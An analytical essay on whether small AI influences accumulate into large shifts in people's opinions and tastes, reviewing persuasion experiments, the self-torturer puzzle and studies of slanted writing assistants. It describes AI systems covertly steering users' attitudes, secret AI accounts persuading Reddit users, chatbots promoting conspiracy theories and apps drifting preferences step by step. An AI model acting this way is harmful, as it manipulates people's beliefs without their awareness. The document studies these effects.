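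Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer the same question twice. The control situations are a poor check on this because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this tendency as an explanation.

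A larger experiment, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), followed 400 people after an AI-guided conversation meant to make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The gain over the control group was the same 14 days later as immediately afterwards. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who had talked with a chatbot programmed to favour moral duties lost part of the resulting shift within two weeks but remained above their starting point. Those whose chatbot favoured judging acts by their consequences showed no clear loss.

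These findings are compatible with the ten-month follow-up. A shift that keeps 83% of its size each month still has about 91% of it after two weeks. To detect that loss, Teng and colleagues would have had to distinguish a shift of 0.47 points from one of 0.43 in a sample of 47 people. Even the experiment with 400 people could only rule out a loss of about half or more.

Retention over days matters most for people who use an AI system daily. If 83% of a shift remains after a month of steady fading, more than 99% remains after one day. With a daily push of a tenth of a point, the total shift would then level off at about 16 points. Faster losses in the first few days would lower that figure, and measurements taken only at the start and end of a fortnight can't show how much of a shift fades overnight.

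### Influences that oppose or replace each other

An opposing influence can offset a shift that would otherwise last. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and it could substantially raise or lower belief. Later corrections reversed the increases. Someone who hears from rival parties, newspapers and friends may therefore end up close to where they started, even if each source is persuasive.

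Opposing messages cancel out only if both reach the person and are about equally strong. In an experiment, everyone assigned to receive a correction gets it, but a user who has come to distrust other sources may never look for one. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the companies behind the most capable systems could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If two rival campaigns used the same model, their effects would not cancel out if it argued well for one side and refused to argue for the other.

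An AI system may also replace an influence that the person would have met anyway. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a tax proposal instead of reading a newspaper column with the same slant. Even if the chatbot moves them, the induced shift is close to zero, because the column would have moved them about as far. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question how much other persuasion AI displaces. Their control group talked about neutral topics, so the 12.9 points measure the effect of persuasion compared with none, which is rarely the alternative during an election campaign.

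### The missing effects outside experiments

If AI can change minds as well as the experiments suggest, its effects should already be visible in public life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by AI adverts should have favoured the Republicans.

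According to Tadepalli, foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread among real audiences. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to this apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and judges current AI to be somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The accounts changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of users, but they did not have to compete for attention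 because everyone who posted had asked for replies of this kind.

In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute lists several reports of people using AI for influence, including extremist groups that used it to expand recruitment. It notes that such examples do not reveal how effective the influence was.

The election results are better evidence against sudden persuasion than against drift. Polls would already reflect a change in opinion that had built up over several years, so the results could match the polls however large that change was. Tadepalli also deliberately excludes recommender systems, on which much of the case for accumulation is based.

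Slow drift would be hard to see. The shift that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks was barely detectable in a randomised comparison of 2,566 people, and outside an experiment there is no control group. Experiments often end too early to detect drift. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that studies frequently measure attitudes only once, right after a single exposure. Its own dataset follows people who discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks.

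This reply doesn't work for every version of the accumulation view. If AI had moved hundreds of millions of people by tens of points in the same direction, surveys that repeat the same questions every year would probably show a break in the trend, even if nobody could prove the cause. The absence of a known case is evidence against large, shared shifts in political opinion so far. It is much weaker evidence against users drifting in different directions, or against changes in tastes and habits that pollsters seldom ask about.

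## The case that drift is acceptable if every step could be refused

People who hold the stepwise-choice view object only to influences that a person could not freely have refused, so better surveys would not settle the dispute with them.

### Where the test comes from

The per-interaction test borrows from a debate about public policy. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended small changes to the way organisations present choices. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) quotes their definition, under which a nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives, and must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but no longer selling cake isn't, because it removes an option. Sunstein also counts reminders, warnings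 and satnav directions as nudges, because people can ignore them.

Thaler and Sunstein admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". The bioethicist Saghai offers one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013). An influence preserves freedom of choice if the person keeps at least the options they had before and could easily avoid doing what it encourages if they didn't want to do it. To avoid it easily, they must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers. Nothing in the situation may seriously interfere with either ability, as time pressure, stress, tiredness and distraction often do. When an influence affects many people, the standard is what an average member of the group could manage.

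Saghai's definition of an easily resistible influence requires more than a quick way to refuse. It excludes a television drug advert in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people, because viewers can resist the advert only with effort. It also excludes an experiment in which researchers led people to believe, falsely, that they had loved asparagus as children, because the deception made the influence hard to resist. By the same standard, a visible close button would not be enough to make a companion chatbot's guilt appeal easy for a lonely user to resist at midnight.

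Neither definition implies that a long series of influences is acceptable whenever each one is easy to resist. Saghai limits the account to control over "particular choices", and even there doesn't treat easy resistance as enough to make an influence acceptable, since the influencer may have no right to interfere. According to *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (2023), theorists typically hold that being hard to resist counts significantly, but not decisively, against a nudge. The stepwise-choice view goes further than its sources by treating easy refusal and reversal as enough, and by extending the verdict on each step to the whole series.

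### Reasons to judge one step at a time

This view leaves the decision with the people whose preferences are at stake. A regulator limiting how far someone's tastes may move would have to decide how much change is too much, possibly against that person's wishes. Checking only whether the person could refuse each step requires no opinion on whether novels are better than short videos.

The test is also practical. An auditor can count the taps needed to decline a suggestion, time how long it takes to restore a setting, and watch whether typical users find the option. A developer can do the same before release, whereas measuring an induced shift in preferences requires estimating a baseline and may mean waiting a year.

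Gradual influence is also an ordinary part of life. A friend who recommends an album every week can change someone's taste in music over a few years, and teachers and novels can change people's preferences just as gradually. Saghai rejects the idea that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if people have expressly consented to it, because that standard would rule out even the most trivial everyday practices. A defender of the stepwise-choice view can ask why software should need express consent when friends don't.

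Saghai also argues that some liberties matter more than others, and that people most need control over the broad shape of their lives. Many everyday choices hardly affect that shape, so a slight push on one of them, from a single clip or suggested word, needs no special justification. However, the same argument can also be used against drift, because a hundred such choices may together decide something that matters a good deal, such as whether a person still reads books.

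### One hundred steps that all pass

An invented example shows how that could happen. A reader has two free hours every evening and wants to spend 110 minutes on books and 10 on short clips. Each evening, an app that plans their time offers to move another minute from books to clips. On any evening, the reader can decline the offer or restore the original plan with one tap. An auditor also fails any step that changes the plan by more than two minutes. The reader accepts every offer and comes to want each new plan.

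| Evening | Minutes of clips offered | Minutes the reader wants just before the offer | Gap between the offer and that wish | Gap between the offer and the original wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| 50 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 110 | 109 | 1 | 100 |

By the hundredth evening, the reader spends 110 minutes on clips and 10 on books, even though every step passed the test. The test has failed in three ways.

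Limiting each step to t minutes doesn't limit the total, which can reach nt minutes after n evenings. If the auditor cut the limit from two minutes to half a minute, the same change would take 200 evenings instead of 50. The drift could stop early if the effects of earlier steps fade, but that protection would depend on the reader's psychology, which the auditor hasn't examined. The time spent refusing also adds up. Someone who takes two seconds to decline each of 300 suggestions a day spends ten minutes a day declining them.

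Suppose the reader would refuse any plan more than five minutes away from what they want. If they compared each plan with their original wish, they would refuse on the sixth evening. But each offer they accept moves the wish by a minute, so the gap never exceeds one minute. They could apply their standard carefully every evening and never find a reason to refuse.

Saghai's account helps explain why the reader might notice nothing. People are likely to become aware of an unwelcome influence when it conflicts with preferences, goals or beliefs that are already strong and settled. Saghai argues that if someone has no preference yet and an influence creates one, the criterion of easy resistance doesn't apply, because the person has no contrary wish to act on. Saghai softens this in a reply to critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), and allows that such influences may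 or may not be easy to resist. The reader with the app is an intermediate case, because they start with a contrary wish and lose it a minute at a time.

On the hundredth evening, the reader can still restore the original plan with one tap. But that would remove 100 minutes of clips that they now want to watch, so they leave the button alone, and the developer may take this as a sign that the reader is satisfied. Restoring the plan also wouldn't bring back the reader's earlier liking for books.

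These failures can occur separately. With no limit on the total, a reader whose wishes never changed might accept a hundred small increases through inattention, then notice the result and restore the old plan. A reader whose wishes did change might come across an old diary and want to go back, even though no single offer had looked objectionable. And one persuasive conversation could remove the wish to undo its effect, without a series of small changes.

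### The self-torturer

Philosophers have long discussed cases in which sensible steps lead to a terrible outcome. The best known is from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are so small that he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may compare any settings, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He can then either leave it there or permanently turn it up by one, and he receives $10,000 each time he turns it up.

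Every week he seems to have a good reason to turn up the dial, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always turns it up, after about 19 years he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to setting 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

The man can refuse every step, and he knows exactly what is on offer. Being free to refuse each step therefore does not guarantee an acceptable total, even for someone well informed. But the device would fail the per-interaction test, because he can never turn the dial down. With a working off switch he could escape, and he would want to because his preferences have not changed, whereas someone whose preferences have drifted may not want to use the switch. The puzzle therefore illustrates only the lack of a limit on the total.

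Quinn's solution is for the man to make a reasonable plan before he starts, stop at the planned setting, and treat the plan as binding unless he learns something new. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains only the mistake of someone who made a plan. A man who never made one and ends up at 1,000 has gone wrong in much the same way, without breaking any resolution. White would judge his choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted any. For the reader with the app, that would mean judging the sixtieth evening by a limit they could sensibly have set on the first. The original wish would then count even if the reader had never turned it into a rule.

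Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reject the search for a faulty step. They say the man has a vague project, which is to live a life relatively free of pain. He succeeds only if he declines the money often enough, but no particular refusal is essential. Writing a book has the same structure. An author who always chooses to read one more newspaper article will never finish, even though reading any one of them on a Sunday afternoon wouldn't prevent it.

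Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even though no action in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". Someone with a vague project must act on it often enough, and may do so even when something else looks better. The self-torturer must therefore stop somewhere, and may stop at a reasonable setting even though the next one would bring him more money and no noticeable extra pain. If someone offered him only one of these steps, he could rationally take it. On this account, a better test of single steps would not find the mistake, because no step is irrational on its own.

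They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who faces the same choices but forgets the earlier ones each time. He reasonably believes that an accidental injury is causing his pain, and he has no reason to expect further offers. Each of his decisions seems rational given what he knows, yet he too ends up in agony. This is a problem for the stepwise-choice view because the two men accept identical offers, but only one of them could have foreseen the result. A user who treats each suggestion as a one-off is closer to the amnesiac, and being free to refuse it gives them less control over the cumulative effect.

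Other philosophers think one of the steps is a mistake. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap, also called the sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, a few grains would still be a heap. So at some point taking a grain must not leave a heap, even if nobody can say when. Elson argues that the claim that the next $10,000 is always worth the extra pain must also fail at some point. Similarly, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that the aim of avoiding pain is a matter of degree rather than vague, so every increase in pain counts for something.

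To illustrate with invented numbers in the spirit of Elson's model, suppose each payment is worth 5 units to the man. The first advance adds a third of a unit of pain, and each later advance adds a third more than the one before. The tenth advance is still worth taking because it adds about 4.4 units of pain, but the eleventh adds about 5.9, which is more than the payment is worth. If he continues, his total pain exceeds the value of all the money by the sixteenth advance.

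If Elson is right, an auditor who tests single steps could in principle find the bad one. The auditor would have to weigh what each step is worth to the person, which is far harder than counting taps, and the borderline might still be impossible to locate. The calculation also needs a single scale of value for the whole series. The self-torturer has one because his preferences never change, but the preferences of the reader with the app do change, so the assessment of the hundred evenings depends on whether it uses the reader's preferences from the first evening or the last.

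### The harmless torturers

The self-torturer's steps all come from one device, but in 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the steps come from many people. It begins in what he calls the bad old days, when a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on an instrument connected to his victim. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but after a thousand turns the victim is in severe pain.

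The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims end the day in the same severe pain as before, but none of the torturers has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks they are obviously still acting wrongly, and gives two possible explanations. One is that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer inflicts a large total amount of suffering, spread over a thousand people. The other is that each torturer belongs to a group whose members together inflict severe pain and know that they do.

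To choose between them, Parfit imagines that one morning only one torturer turns up. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as after 500 turns, and he presses his button once. Parfit believes this man also acts wrongly, since it can't matter morally whether he adds to pain caused by other torturers or by nature. Parfit therefore prefers to count each person's own small contributions.

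A defender of the stepwise-choice view can point out that the victims never had a chance to refuse. The case therefore doesn't show that people can object to influences they freely accepted. But it does undermine the separate defence that an influence too small to notice can't matter. It also shows that auditing one product at a time can miss the total effect. If a feed, a writing assistant, a shopping site and a companion app each moved the reader 25 minutes towards clips, no developer would have a record of the 100-minute change. And if Parfit is right about the single torturer, a developer can't dismiss a small push by saying that the user's tastes were already moving that way.

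*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) discusses a later example of Parfit's that doesn't depend on effects people can't feel. Suppose a group can spare either one person half a million minutes of pain, about a year, or a million other people one minute each. Helping the one person seems clearly better. But if just over a million people face this choice once for each member of their community, and always help the one person, everyone is spared half a million minutes on their own turn and suffers a million minutes, one at a time, on the others' turns. Each person ends up with an extra year of pain. A rule that seems right for every single choice can therefore leave everyone worse off when people always follow it.

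### What defenders can answer

Defenders can reply that people can review the whole path. The reader could look back every few months and decide whether they like where they have ended up. This answers the objection that nothing limits the total change, provided that the reader can see the total and act on it. It also answers the objection that the point of comparison keeps moving, if the review shows what they wanted on the first evening. Tenenbaum and Raffman offer some support for this reply. They point out that someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web usually stops in time to finish it, even though they set no stopping point and one more second online would never have done any harm.

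The memo writer, though, still wants to finish the memo, whereas the reader who looks back from the hundredth evening will probably approve of the path, because the path produced the preferences they are using to judge it. So a review doesn't solve the problem of the unwanted reversal. A record of free choices also doesn't establish that only the reader's present approval counts, because that is a claim about whether their present or earlier self has authority.

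People must also carry out the review, not just be able to. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew the same distinction about resistance in his comment on Saghai's account, where he separated having a capacity to resist from exercising it. Even people who try to look back may misjudge what has influenced them. Glickman and Sharot's participants, for example, underrated the effect of the biased algorithm relative to the accurate one.

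A second reply is to keep the test but lengthen the period it covers. An auditor who treats all hundred evenings as one interaction will see a change of 100 minutes instead of one minute. This limits the total change, measured from the first evening. Shorter periods can only slow the drift. If the auditor allows 25 minutes of change in every 25 evenings and then starts afresh, the drift passes all four audits and the reader still ends up with 110 minutes of clips.

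Even if the period covers the whole history, the reader may be able to restore the original plan with one tap and not want to. Lengthening the period also removes much of the test's appeal, because the auditor can no longer finish before release and has to decide how much change is too much and how much of it the app caused. Those decisions require a different test, one that measures cumulative influence.

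The most far-reaching reply is that a ban on cumulative influence would forbid education. A student may take a hundred music lessons, each of which they could have skipped, and come to love works that bored them at the start. They don't want their old tastes back, and nobody thinks the teacher has wronged them. Any rule that prohibited the app merely because the reader's preferences had changed a great deal, or because they no longer wanted their old ones back, would prohibit the music lessons as well.

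This reply fixes none of the three failures, but it limits what critics can infer from them, particularly from the fact that a person doesn't want to reverse the drift. Someone who chooses not to undo a change in their preferences may have lost something they valued or learned to value something better.

Critics can respond that the per-interaction test leaves out relevant features of the lessons. Unlike the amnesiac, the student usually knows that the lessons form a course and roughly what the course is for. A good teacher also gives reasons. Saghai classes rational persuasion as fully noncontrolling because the listener can weigh the reasons, whereas a nudge works mainly through quick responses that involve little deliberation. The contrast isn't perfect, because small children don't choose their schooling and friends rarely explain why they keep playing the same records. Still, it suggests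 that a defender who compares the app to education should ask whether users could see where the steps were leading, as well as whether they could refuse each one.

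## Whether writing with a biased assistant changes what people think

Experiments have found that people who write with a biased assistant afterwards report opinions closer to the view it favors, including some who accept none of its suggested text. Each suggestion is so easy to ignore that it would pass almost any test that evaluates interactions one at a time.

### An assistant with a view on social media

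Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show that writing with a biased assistant can change what people think about a public issue. They recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. The page imitated Reddit, and replies had to be at least five sentences long. About a third of the participants wrote unaided, another third wrote with an assistant that argued for social media, and the rest wrote with one that argued against it.

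The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. About 1.5 seconds after a participant stopped typing, a continuation began to appear in grey, letter by letter. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

To bias GPT-3's suggestions, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. This was too weak on its own. Whenever a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, the suggestions switched to that view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its endings to sentences participants had begun.

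A separate group of 500 people judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. Participants without an assistant praised social media in 28% of their sentences and criticised it in 38%. Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence matched its bias. Doubling the odds raises the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the share of critical ones from 38% to about 55%. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted only 11.5% whole.

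When the researchers then surveyed participants' own opinions, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 SD, and the critical assistant moved it by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Both shifts are about six times the one Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot, although the writing task took only about six minutes. A likely reason is that everyone who used the writing assistant saw its slant while working out an answer about social media, whereas basic income seldom came up in the chatbot conversations.

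Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought before the discussion. Random assignment should have given the groups similar starting views, but using the assistant shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. If people misremember where they started, they will tend to underestimate how far their views have drifted.

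Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion", in which a language model shifts opinions by making some views easier to express than others. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it doesn't require someone to compose a message to convince an audience, because a model can acquire a slant by accident from its training. The slant may also vary with the user and the topic, which makes it hard to find.

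### Measuring attitudes before the writing

The 2023 experiment covered one fairly mild topic and did not measure what people thought beforehand. Four of its five authors worked on the larger study that followed, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

In the first of the study's two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed testing with unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people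 who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who had written unaided. If opinions on testing vary about as much as those on basic income did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, this difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation.

The list had a weaker effect than the assistant. Both groups could read the same arguments, so new information can't be the whole explanation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing with an assistant, because people saw the list once, before they started, but saw suggestions repeatedly while deciding what to say next. A list that reappeared at every pause might have had as strong an effect.

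About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and the shift appeared among them too. Because they chose to refuse, they may differ in other ways from the people who wrote unaided, but this probably makes the finding stronger. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who refused everything in 2026 probably included more opponents of testing than the comparison group did. That would have made them look less favourable to testing after writing, yet they were closer to the assistant's view than the comparison group was.

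The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4, a stronger model, and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News describes a participant who typed "In my view" and got a continuation saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier attitudes towards its side, while people who wrote without it did not move. This rules out the possibility that the groups simply started with different opinions.

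The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately after they wrote, but neither measure reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, a Cornell University information scientist who worked on both studies, saying "nothing helped". The result surprised the team, because similar warnings had reduced the effect of misinformation in other research.

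These findings pose a problem for the stepwise-choice view. An auditor who applies a per-interaction test can count the suggestions people accept, and would treat a refusal as proof that the person stayed in control. But writers who refused suggestions still shifted their opinions toward the assistant's slant. The suggestions may also fail Saghai's stricter standard, which requires that people can notice a pressure and resist it. The warned participants' opinions moved as far as everyone else's, even though they knew what to look for.

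### What happens at the cursor

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) explores why a suggestion might affect someone who rejects it. The researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewer played back a recording of the session, paused it at events such as the arrival of a suggestion, and asked what the person had been thinking.

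The interviews suggest that writers adopt the assistant's ideas in three steps. First, the suggestion catches the writer's attention, often in the middle of a thought. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. The writer then decides whether to include it, and most participants needed only to broadly agree with it. One participant who had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer makes the idea their own by rewording it or adding an example from their life.

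A suggestion could set the direction of an essay even when the participant rejected it. Two participants disliked what the assistant proposed and wrote a rebuttal, so they discussed its topic instead of one of their own. Another typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Bhat and colleagues think the feeling of control may have hidden the influence of these suggestions.

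The researchers analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions to see whether the pattern held more widely. The typical participant with an assistant took about a quarter of their words from it but finished only 10% sooner, possibly because reading suggestions used up much of the time saved. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were nearly four times as high when the participant had seen at least one suggestion about it. They were 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only text that participants had written themselves.

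These odds somewhat overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continued what the participant had begun writing, so someone already writing about loneliness would also have seen more suggestions about loneliness. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote unaided, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying in touch with friends and making contacts around the world.

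This account fits the finding that views shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, since they still saw the slanted ideas. If it is right, thinking before the suggestions start may help. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The experiments did not test whether doing so protects people better than a warning does.

### Objections to the experiments

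Participants received a fixed payment ($1.50 in the 2023 experiment), so they had a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly. Haste explains part of the effect on their writing. Jakesch and colleagues scored posts from −1 (entirely critical) to +1 (entirely favourable). The assistants shifted scores by 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. This gap may exaggerate the role of haste, since accepting more text makes people finish sooner. Haste can't easily explain the survey results, because clicking one answer takes no longer than clicking another.

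Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, though only about 14% of those in the 2023 study guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. The 2026 warnings provide a further check because they made the experiment's purpose much more obvious. If guessing the purpose had driven the results, the warned group should have answered differently from the rest.

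People may also have answered the survey to match what they had just written, which is harder to rule out. Someone who has spent five minutes listing the harms of social media may call it harmful to be consistent, or because the harms are fresh in their mind. Either would change a survey answer without changing a lasting attitude. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism, and that cognitive dissonance, self-perception and easier recall of the slanted arguments are all still possible explanations.

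Both studies measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the change lasted. A survey some weeks later would help. The second 2026 experiment also measured attitudes earlier, but that only shows where people started. Jakesch and colleagues describe the shift they caused as "likely transient". If it faded as much as the effect of the persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed for 5 to 10 months, a shift of 0.22 SD would shrink to about 0.03 SD.

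All three studies also share authors (Naaman, Jakesch and Bhat), and the 1,291 logs in *Reactive Writers* come from the 2023 experiment, so its analysis of topics is not an independent replication. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, a separate team, Saumure and Meyer, had people write an opinionated message and then showed them a version that a language model had made more positive or more negative. The revisions substantially changed what people ended up writing, and people whose first message was negative resisted them less. This supports the finding that a biased assistant changes what people write, but not the further claim that it changes their attitudes.

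### Slant in ordinary assistants

Jakesch and colleagues made their model strongly one-sided to find out what such a system could do. A work email assistant will usually be less one-sided, so the shifts of about 0.2 SD are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary products in one sitting. Several studies have looked for a slant in assistants that nobody had asked to take sides.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues gave nine language models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the models edited it. On most topics the models moved the text consistently towards one side, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly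 leaned the same way, so a writer who changes assistants may keep being pushed in the same direction, and the effects could accumulate.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Warning writers that this could happen made them no more likely to edit. If such text also changed the writers' attitudes, it might push people on opposite sides further apart without moving the average opinion.

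By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of an assistant was associated with more neutral writing. In the study, 100 people were asked to write about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to a chatbot. Those who let it write much of their essay produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have let it write more.

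Ordinary assistants therefore change what people appear to believe, in more than one direction. These three studies examined texts and readers' impressions of them, so they don't establish that the writers' own attitudes changed. They are evidence against one defence of the per-interaction test, that people will correct a suggestion that misrepresents them. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers were free to correct the text but usually left it unchanged.

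Slanted text can also affect people who didn't write it. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to examine what happens when those readers then write posts of their own. Each person's opinion is a weighted average, with weight λ on what they originally thought and the rest on what their contacts post. The assistant keeps a share m of each opinion it edits and replaces the remainder with a fixed position of its own. Let B be the average change it would make by editing everyone's original opinion once. If everyone uses it, everyone is equally stubborn and influence between contacts is mutual, average opinion eventually shifts by

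B(1 − λ)/(1 − m(1 − λ)).

This has the same form as the ceiling in the model of pushes and retention, with m(1 − λ) as the retention. Suppose the assistant keeps 90% of each opinion. If people give their original views a weight of 10%, the final shift is 4.7 times B. If they give those views a weight of 50%, the shift is slightly smaller than B, so the network doesn't amplify the slant. In simulations on part of Twitter's real follower network, where 60% of users edited their posts about abortion with one of the language models, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off change. The simulations used edits from a real language model but assumed how willing users were to change their minds.

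### Repeated use

None of the experiments by Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues tested repeated use. Each participant wrote one piece with one assistant, so the results estimate the effect of a single use but not how long it lasts.

Jakesch and colleagues argue that their design underestimates the influence even a weakly slanted model could have, because people use real assistants regularly. This depends on whether the effects last and whether later suggestions work as well as the first ones. Interviews by Bhat and colleagues gave mixed evidence on later suggestions. Two participants came to trust the assistant and said they had started pressing the tab key without reading whole sentences, while three others found it more and more irritating.

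No published experiment seems to have tracked people's attitudes as they wrote repeatedly with a slanted assistant. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes closest, but it studied repeated chatbot conversations instead of writing. Over successive sessions, participants in every condition saw the chatbot as more competent and useful and felt closer to it. If writing assistants gain trust in the same way, people might examine later suggestions less carefully, but growing trust is not itself a change of opinion on an issue.

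An experiment to settle the matter would need to vary only the number of slanted sessions. For example, four groups could each write one short piece a week about the same policy for 12 weeks. The assistant would be slanted in all 12 sessions for one group, in the last four for another, in only the last for a third, and never for the fourth. All groups would finish on the same day, so the three that used a slanted assistant would differ in how many slanted sessions they had, but not in how recent the last one was.

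The table gives illustrative figures for what such an experiment might find if one session moved attitudes by 0.05 SD, about a quarter of the effect in 2023. Retention of 96% a week is close to the rate estimated earlier from the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| What happens from week to week | Shift after 1 slanted session | After 4 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of the shift survives and each session adds a full push | 0.05 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.48 SD |
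| 50% survives and each session adds a full push | 0.05 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Each session only restores what has faded | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |

About 85 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one session and 12 in the top row. In the middle row, where 12 sessions add only another 0.05 SD, the experiment would need more than 6,000 people per group. A small study that found no accumulation would rule out the effect in the top row but not the one in the middle row.

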